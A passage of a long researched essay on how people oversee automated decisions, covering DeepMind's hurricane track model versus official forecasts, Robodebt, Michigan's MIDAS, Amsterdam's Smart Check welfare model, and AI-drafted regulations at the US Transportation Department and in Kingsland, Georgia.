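| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. That understates the difference at 72 hours, when the model's error was 18% smaller. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equally accurate for the first 36 hours, but the model's error was 27% smaller at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120. The official forecasters had an excellent year there too, with record accuracy from 24 hours onwards.

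The five-day results are the least certain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

Forecasters could usually see the model's prediction before they issued their own, so these figures also don't compare people working alone with a machine working alone. The official errors come from forecasts made after weighing the model's prediction against the rest of the evidence. For track forecasts, that review often added more error than it removed.

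Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model kept its lead in 2026, with five-day track errors up to 30% smaller than the official ones by September 6. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Franklin also co-authored DeepMind's scientific paper on the model, but track error is a simple distance, which leaves little room for a favourable interpretation.

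*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports, from Franklin's updated preliminary figures, that the model was still ahead in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in mid-October. The Center published its verification of the 2025 season in March 2026, so its final figures for 2026 will probably appear in spring 2027. They will provide little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes, because there was only one, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

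#### The Center's claim to be the most skilful

Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science operations officer, took a different view in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He said analysis of many storms shows that the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent", ahead of any individual model.

Forecasters use "skill" in a technical sense. It is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the way past storms behaved:

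skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's average error at 48 hours in the Atlantic was 191 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 74% and DeepMind's model 78%. Hogsett's statement is therefore wrong about most track forecasts in 2025. The statement is more accurate over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, when the official Atlantic forecasts beat every individual model with a full record, which DeepMind's model does not have yet.

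The statement is also more accurate for intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. In 2025 the official forecasts and DeepMind's model were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the official forecasts were more accurate at every interval in the eastern Pacific.

### What track error leaves out

#### Consistency and Hurricane Lowell

People preparing for a hurricane need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. When the models shift, forecasters usually move the official track gradually until they are confident that the change is real. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady.

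Hurricane Lowell tested this approach in September 2026. Hawaii declared a state of emergency as the storm neared, the third to threaten the state in three weeks (Gilbert, *Hurricane Lowell remains powerful Category 4 as Hawaii braces for possible impacts*, 2026). Four days ahead, the official forecast had Lowell's centre passing west of Niʻihau, the westernmost inhabited island (Big Island Now, *Lowell forecast to be west of Niʻihau by Monday afternoon*, 2026). On September 5 the Center issued a tropical storm watch for Niʻihau and neighbouring Kauaʻi (Maui Now, *Lowell forecast to make turn north on Sunday*, 2026).

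The next afternoon the guidance moved east, towards the islands. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 44* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model and several others were on the eastern side of the range, so the forecaster on duty moved the official track "a little more eastward". The forecaster also expected Lowell's strong winds to reach further on its eastern side, and the Center issued a hurricane watch for both islands.

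DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Lowell, but its predictions shifted erratically before settling on the eastward trend. The official track moved east more steadily, and Franklin thought it settled on the right path sooner. Both findings can be true because the average counts every predicted position equally, including those far out at sea, while people in Hawaii mainly needed to know how close the storm would come on one night.

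This is one expert's reading of one storm. Steadiness also did not guarantee early warning. The Center issued the hurricane watch about one day, rather than the usual two, before forecasters expected tropical-storm conditions to begin.

#### Rapid intensification and Hurricane Melissa

A storm intensifies rapidly if its maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours. A forecast that misses this can leave people preparing for a weaker storm than the one that arrives, even if the predicted track is exactly right.

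Melissa, which struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, is the Center's best example of a forecaster improving on the guidance. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, forecasters predicted that it would reach 125 knots. They later gave nearly three days' notice that it would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better. But the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead.

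Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the Center predict both the intensification and the landfall. This is compatible with Reinhart's account, because the model's early prediction of an extreme outcome may have made forecasters more willing to predict one, and they could still improve on its wind speed forecasts. Melissa killed 93 people across the Caribbean, by preliminary counts, so even with an unusually good forecast, much depends on how people are able to respond.

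From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts also detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did. But two of those three seasons came before the AI models, so this is weaker evidence that forecasters will keep their advantage.

#### Warnings and observations

A hurricane's forecast track doesn't show whether a family's street will flood. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, says that forecasters translate the forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

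This is a good reason to employ forecasters, but a weaker reason to have them adjust the track. The Center could publish DeepMind's track unchanged and still have people write the warnings.

Forecasters also improve the guidance before they review it. When Hurricanes Humberto and Imelda were close together in 2025, the Center had a research aircraft circle both weather systems on the same flight for the first time. The measurements gave the models more data to start from, a contribution that would not be included in a count of forecasters' good and bad overrides.

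### From correcting forecasts to setting limits

In July 2014, The Weather Company, a private forecaster, moved its meteorologists away from editing individual forecasts before publication, which had added at least two hours. The company considered full automation but thought people still improved forecasts for roughly the first 60 hours, especially for rain, snow and unusual weather. It therefore adopted an arrangement that Rose, Eck and colleagues call "human over the loop" in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*. Forecasts now went out with no delay for human review.

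Forecasters instead drew shapes on a map and attached instructions to them. Some instructions added wording to the forecast, such as a mention of scattered frost. Others, called filters, limited what the automated forecast could predict. Rose and colleagues describe a fictional forecaster who expects snow near Lake Superior to melt during the day. The forecaster draws an area around the shore, chooses a filter that prevents snow from accumulating, applies it only below 800 feet and sets it to expire that evening. Until then, the filter applies to every forecast for that area, including those from later model runs.

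A filter is a small, temporary rule, so a forecaster who writes one is in the policy loop, but only on the execution loop for the forecasts.

The change saved a lot of time. In a 2015 staff survey, one forecaster said it had cut the work on a third of the country from up to two hours to about 30 minutes. Temperature and rain forecasts also became more accurate, but Rose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a new core forecasting system that the company introduced at the same time. Another forecaster found it hard to accept that their earlier edits had helped less than they had believed.

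The survey also shows what people need if they are to control a system through rules:

- **They need to see the results.** Forecasters could check any single place quickly, but maps of the new forecast could take half an hour or more to appear. One described working on cloud and temperature forecasts as "flying blind".
- **They need to know when a rule has failed.** One forecaster had heard that the system predicted winds of only 10–20 mph in Myrtle Beach as a tropical storm came ashore nearby. A filter could have corrected this, but only if someone had noticed.
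- **They need the authority to act.** Managers discouraged some corrections, and even forbade some, because they made the company's maps look ragged.

The forecasters also complained that predictions flip-flopped: the chance of rain in one place might go from 80% to 20% and then to 60% as new data arrived. Lowell raised the same problem. A rule could reduce it without a person adjusting each forecast. For example, the Hurricane Center could publish a track that moved only halfway towards the model's latest prediction every six hours. If the model jumped 80 miles east and then jumped back, the published track would have moved only 40 miles. But if the shift was real, the published track would still be 10 miles short after three forecasts. Someone would have to decide how much delay to accept for a steadier forecast, and could test different versions of the rule on past storms.

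The Center already uses rules of this kind as guidance. One of its consensus aids weights models by their past performance and corrects their biases, and in 2025 its track errors were usually within about 10% of the official forecast's. Forecasters also apply a similar rule informally. As Isaias approached Florida in October 2026, the physics-based models predicted a path further west than the AI models did. The Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) explains that the official track leaned towards DeepMind's model and that consensus aid because they had been the most accurate that year.

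If the Center relied more on such rules, forecasters could spend more time on intensity, warnings and storms that look unusual. They would still have to decide which models to trust for which purpose. A rule that always favoured AI would have been a mistake in 2025, when the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well but was worse than a simple statistical baseline at predicting intensity.

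They would also have to keep checking, because developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, Meszaros reports, but update physics-based models once a year at best. A rule based on last season's errors may therefore apply to a model that nobody has tested through a full season.

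## Whether people control a rule they did not write

A Weather Company forecaster who writes a filter knows what it will do. The 2016 article on autonomous weapons in The Conversation was mainly about rules that people write in this way. But much of the software that now scores patients, defendants and benefit claimants has learned its rules from data, and often nobody can read them.

### What people choose when software learns the rule

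Suppose a city wants software to pick out the welfare applications that need a closer look. Its staff do not write a rule such as "investigate anyone with three previous addresses". They make four choices, and the training process produces the rule:

1. They choose what the software should predict. Nobody can measure whether an application "deserves" a closer look, so they pick something they can measure, such as whether investigators found a mistake in similar applications. This stand-in is a proxy.
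2. They choose the past cases it learns from. If earlier investigators were harder on one group, the software may learn to be harder on it too.
3. They set a threshold, the score above which the software flags an application.
4. They decide what a flag leads to, which could be a phone call, a home visit or an immediate stop to payments.

The threshold's effect is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with a serious mistake, and the software scores each application from 0 to 100.

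| Threshold | Applications investigated | Mistakes found | False alarms | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| 60 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| 40 | 400 | 88 | 312 | 12 |

The software is the same in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 finds 30 more mistakes but puts 80 more blameless people under investigation, fewer than three for each extra mistake found. Lowering it from 60 to 40 finds another 28 mistakes but puts another 222 blameless people under investigation, about eight for each. An official who chooses 40 over 60 is therefore deciding that finding one more mistake is worth investigating about eight blameless people.

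If the score were a reliable probability *p* that an application contains a mistake, two values would determine the threshold. Let *M* be the harm of missing a mistake and *H* the harm of investigating someone needlessly. Investigating does more good than harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

p > H / (H + M)

If the two harms are equal, the city should investigate only applications that are more likely than not to contain a mistake. If missing a mistake is eight times as bad as the other harm, it should investigate any application with more than about an 11% chance of containing one. *H* and *M* are value judgements that can end up among the technical settings, like the discount rate in a climate model.

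*H* also depends on what a flag leads to. A threshold of 40 may be reasonable if the city only phones people to ask for a missing payslip. If a new manager starts suspending payments as soon as the software flags someone, the same threshold would cut off 312 households that had done nothing wrong, though nobody had changed the software.

### Cost as a proxy for need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. This help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

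Sicker people generally cost more, which made the proxy look sensible. But spending also depends on whether people can get care. Black patients had less access, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the software gave them lower scores. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those chosen for extra help instead of 17.7%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites these figures.

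The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of its accuracy would have found little wrong. But choosing cost as the target meant that Black patients got less help than equally sick white patients, though no hospital had adopted that as a policy.

The evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere. Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and this version had 84% less bias in their tests.

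The study also gave later reviewers a specific problem to look for, a misleading prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this "label bias" and tells reviewers to check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital board could discuss that without reading any code, but it would have to do so often. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one health insurer told researchers that it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business".

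### Robodebt

People can also lose control of a rule they wrote themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, and anyone with a calculator could have worked out the debts it assigned.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual earnings. From 2015, the government spread those earnings evenly over the year and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job and honestly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The government would claim that they had been overpaid, and they would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. Some of the supposed debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year.

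Officials had reason to know that this was unlawful before the scheme began. The law magazine LSJ reports that in November 2014 lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, received this advice at the time. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that Social Services raised the need for a change in the law in early 2015, but the proposal still went quickly through Cabinet, with expected savings of A$1.7 billion.

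A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. The mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme told the commission about their sons' deaths by suicide.

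The scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when the government released the commission's findings (Australian Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). He said it cost an estimated A$971 million to set up, run and wind back, and saved A$406 million, for a net loss of A$565 million. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

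Australia had human policy control throughout, by the 2016 article's definition, because people wrote the rule and approved it. The fault was in the policy itself, whereas Citron worried about programmers who change a policy while turning it into code.

The government piloted Robodebt in 2015 and then expanded it, so the pilot did not stop the scheme either. If a pilot measures success by how much money an agency claims back, wrongful claims will make the pilot look more successful.

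Individual appeals came closer to exposing the problem. From 2017, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other people could not easily learn of them. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when facing a Federal Court case.

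Several of the recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would make such a rule harder to adopt or keep:

- Proposals that go to Cabinet should state whether they need a change in the law, with any legal advice on that point attached.
- Departments should document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect.
- Agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms they use in automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them.
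- A public body should have the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.
- The welfare agency should bring tribunal cases that raise important legal questions to the attention of senior officials.

The last of these would connect case-level review to the policy loop. That November, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Attaching the legal advice would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt, because ministers would have had to approve the scheme with the objection in front of them.

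### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud when they failed to answer a questionnaire, shows how much a person can improve on a bad rule. The state eventually reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

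| How the state made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases, according to the AI Incident Database. The final rate of 85% is more useful because it covers all the computer-only cases in the review.

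A person could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This distinction mattered a great deal to them because a fraud finding brought heavy penalties. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start.

Many of the mistakes got past the investigators because the findings relied on averaging a worker's wages over a whole quarter. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, and 72% of the reversed findings had relied on this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned wages in March, which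 is much the same mistake as Robodebt's.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. If Michigan had never used it, the state would have avoided nearly 5,000 of those 6,872 findings without adding investigators. Staff could look into a claimant's circumstances, but many applied the same faulty method as the computer, so they did not provide an independent check.

A small audit would have been enough to show Michigan that something was wrong. If the agency had rechecked 20 randomly chosen fraud findings made by the computer alone in the first month, it could have expected to reverse about 17. It stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, nearly two years after the practice began, and did not start reviewing the old findings until 2016. The people it had wrongly accused waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to STPP (2024), a science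 and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care with Smart Check, a learned model that it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already made these selections, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more mistakes.

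The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what had raised or lowered a score. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

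But staff could read this model and still not know whether it was fair. They had to measure how it treated different groups, and the answer depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the city's data and gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
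| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, because more of them would face a needless investigation. The third suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, a model generally can't satisfy all such definitions of fairness at once. Amsterdam's decision to equalise the second row was as much political as technical. It was meant to ensure that each group would bear a similar share of wrongful investigations.

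The city then changed how much each past case counted and retrained the model. Problem cases involving people of non-Western nationality counted for less, and those involving people of Western nationality counted for more. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the difference between the two groups.

#### Outside advice

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

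The city went ahead anyway. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Green's proposal would have required the city to get public or council approval before using the model.

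#### What the pilot measured

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city wanted to find out whether the model treated groups fairly and whether it chose applications for investigation better than caseworkers did.

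The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold that suited the training data would therefore flag far too many ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised the threshold.

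The reversed bias is harder to explain. With so few applications, some of it may have been chance. The comparison with caseworkers was also weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced their first screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center instead reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Either way, the results were a good reason not to expand Smart Check, but they did not prove it was unfixable.

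#### Who decided to stop

Members of the project team wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months, to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, refused, and in late November 2023 he told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

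### Making it possible to withdraw a rule

Groot Wassink could stop Smart Check within months partly because little depended on it. The city had not permanently replaced its caseworkers, and it had said beforehand what the model needed to achieve. Dutch politicians also had a recent warning from 2021, when the national government resigned after tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

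Robodebt's ministers also had the authority to withdraw their rule, but they had promised A$1.7 billion in savings, so admitting the fault would have created a budget shortfall and embarrassed them. Agencies can reduce this pressure by running the pilot before they count the savings, and by writing down in advance which results would end it. For Smart Check, one such result might have been the model flagging more people than caseworkers did without finding a higher share of mistakes.

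It also matters whether the government has to justify its model or the people affected have to disprove the results. Rotterdam stopped developing an improved version of its welfare model because it could not rule out that some of the data, such as language skills, acted as a proxy for nationality or origin, according to the Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. Under Robodebt, by contrast, welfare recipients had to disprove debts that the government had never established.

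Withdrawing a model does not remove the problem it was meant to solve. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. The city promised to report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. A city that drops a model for bias should test the people who take over its work by the same standard, or it won't know whether applicants are better off.

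The public record of the decision is also poor. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but does not mention that the model failed its test. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still gives the city's predictions from before the pilot, including that the model could choose applications better than staff.

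## Whether review holds when AI drafts the policy

Amsterdam's staff chose what Smart Check should predict and what a flag would lead to, even though they did not write its scoring rule. Some governments now use AI earlier, to draft regulations and ordinances. The 2016 article on autonomous weapons accepted this in principle, since it described an AI that would recommend climate policies for people to review. But officials can approve a finished draft without thinking it through, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves.

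### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation writes safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department had demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees in December. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest.

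According to notes from a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. He said the rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough."

At the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned regulation. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that people would have to obey. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". But an agency uses the preamble to explain the rule, set out its evidence and answer objections, and courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave.

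Some staff were alarmed. They said that writing rules takes expertise in the subject and the law, and that mistakes could lead to injuries or deaths. One expected to end up proofreading the machine's work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

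These reports are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they have done. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

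The US Department of Transportation has since described its use of AI in more general terms. Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was making rulemaking "faster, more effective" and could help staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract, according to CDO Magazine. The department's AI policy (US Department of Transportation, 2026) bases the required oversight on how often staff use a system, how long the use lasts and how much effect it has. By that standard, AI that drafts a safety regulation should get close oversight even if staff use it only once, because the regulation may stay in force for decades.

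The US Department of Transportation also lists its AI uses in its *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). But agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, according to a paper by the law professor Bridget Dooling, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). People outside the department therefore have no reliable way to tell which rules Gemini helped to write.

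### A city manager's chat history

Much more is known about Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions used in making their laws. Most sent little or nothing, but Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions since November 2023. Hsieh described them in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

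In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Before the vote, one city council member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had done it. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026.

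Other documents took even less effort. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings, reports that a single prompt produced an anti-discrimination policy, which the city passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unedited if it meets his needs. Nobody told the council before it voted that AI had written the documents.

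A text that passes unchanged may still have been read. Chat logs show how long Spell spent with ChatGPT, but he or others could have read the drafts elsewhere, and a standard anti-discrimination policy may need few changes. The mistakes that survived are stronger evidence of weak review. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the data centre ordinance refers to a "heavy industrial" zone, which does not exist in Kingsland's code. Anyone who knew the code could have noticed this, and the city had more than two months to look.

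The city also passed the ordinance without a public hearing. Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions, though Spell says one may not have been necessary in this case. He learned of the problem in April at a meeting with an environmental group, and then asked ChatGPT to reword an email so it would not sound "like we broke the law". By then a businessman had asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The businessman withdrew the request in May, and the city's leaders moved to suspend the new rules. ChatGPT did not cause the city to skip the hearing, but a hearing would have given residents a chance to find faults in ChatGPT's draft.

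ChatGPT also influenced how much the city regulated. While Spell was working on rules to stop contaminated water flowing back into the public supply, ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution on fees and write a guide for staff. Spell accepted all three offers, and within two weeks the city had adopted the package with hardly any changes. The package included a $25 annual fee that the water superintendent says should have been a one-time charge.

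Kingsland may not be typical. Spell used a free account, which gave him weaker models than paying customers get, and few cities have revealed enough for a comparison. But undisclosed AI drafting is not new. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that a councillor in Porto Alegre had ChatGPT write an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor changed nothing, and colleagues passed it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

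### Why officials want these tools

Spell uses ChatGPT because Kingsland has a small staff, and he often does work that larger cities give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT took over grunt work and let him spend more time on construction projects. Without it, a city like Kingsland might copy its neighbour's ordinance by hand or have no rules at all, rather than pay a specialist to write better ones.

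Federal agencies' stronger argument is that slow rulemaking does harm. If a safety rule would prevent 20 deaths a year, finishing it a year earlier would save 20 lives, provided the faster rule is as good and survives in court.

AI can also help officials think about a policy without writing it for them. In Everett, Washington, an employee gave ChatGPT a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The answer would give officials more to decide, unlike Kingsland's drafts, which left them little to do except approve.

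Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies treat AI like a capable junior employee. It could summarise research, argue against a proposal and improve the prose, but staff would have to check its work. Ascher would also rule out uses in which checking takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits every relevant precedent.

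Ascher would let agencies generate only as much text as their staff can properly review. The Transportation Department's plan would instead increase the number of drafts after many of the people who could check them have left.

Some objections to AI drafting will weaken as models improve. *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso 2025) found that AI-drafted rules were not ready for use, but that AI summaries of public comments were more promising. That test is nearly two years old, and current models are much better and likely to invent fewer facts and overlook fewer laws. But even a model that made no factual mistakes would need officials to decide how much a government should spend to prevent one death. If they don't, the draft may include an answer that nobody chose.

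In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that more capable tools won't improve decisions if agencies' incentives stay the same. An agency that has already decided to repeal a rule could use AI to produce a more convincing justification. Broughel would make agencies accountable for the results of their policies. This would help expose bad rules, but only after they had taken effect.

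### What the later checks can catch

A federal regulation normally goes through several checks after someone drafts it. These checks were designed for rules that people wrote, but each can still catch some kinds of mistakes in an AI draft.

| Check | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal clearance** | Technical and legal mistakes | Options the draft leaves out |
| **White House review** | Weak cost estimates and conflicts with other agencies | Faults in rules too minor for it to review |
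| **Public comment** | Facts known to the people affected | Objections that nobody at the agency reads |
| **Courts** | Lack of legal authority, ignored evidence and poor reasoning | Faults in rules that nobody challenges |

#### Inside the government

During internal clearance, lawyers, economists and technical specialists review a draft before it leaves the agency. They can find a wrong formula or a misread law if they have time, but they have more trouble noticing a good option that the draft never mentions. Someone who spends months writing a rule usually considers and rejects several alternatives, while someone who receives a finished draft may see only the option it contains. An agency could reduce this problem by choosing among the main options before asking AI to write anything.

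The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, then reviews the more significant rules. It usually has up to 90 days to examine the estimated costs and benefits and ask other agencies for their views. This review gives the agency a reason to understand its estimates, because it has to defend them to outsiders.

But OIRA works for the president, who was "very excited" about the drafting plan, according to Zerzan. It is well placed to tell whether a rule fits the president's agenda, which is different from checking whether the agency thought the rule through. If many agencies began producing drafts in 30 days, OIRA's staff would also have less time to review each one.

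#### Public comments

After the agency publishes its proposal, anyone can comment, and the agency must respond to the significant points. Comments can reveal facts that neither a model nor an official knows. One comment from an engineer explaining that a valve required by the rule fails in cold weather could matter more than 10,000 letters of support.

Contractors used to sort comments for agencies by photocopying them, cutting them up and putting the pieces into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments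 and detect their sentiment. Such labels help staff work through many comments, but staff could easily miss the engineer's warning if it is just counted as opposition.

Britain's experience suggests that AI is good at finding the main themes in responses to public consultations. The British government built a tool called Consult, which proposes themes for officials to edit and then matches each response to the edited themes. The Scottish Government first used it in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The British government said the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials.

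Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have reread them all. Such a check may be enough to learn what most people think, but it is a weak test of whether the tool missed a rare and important point.

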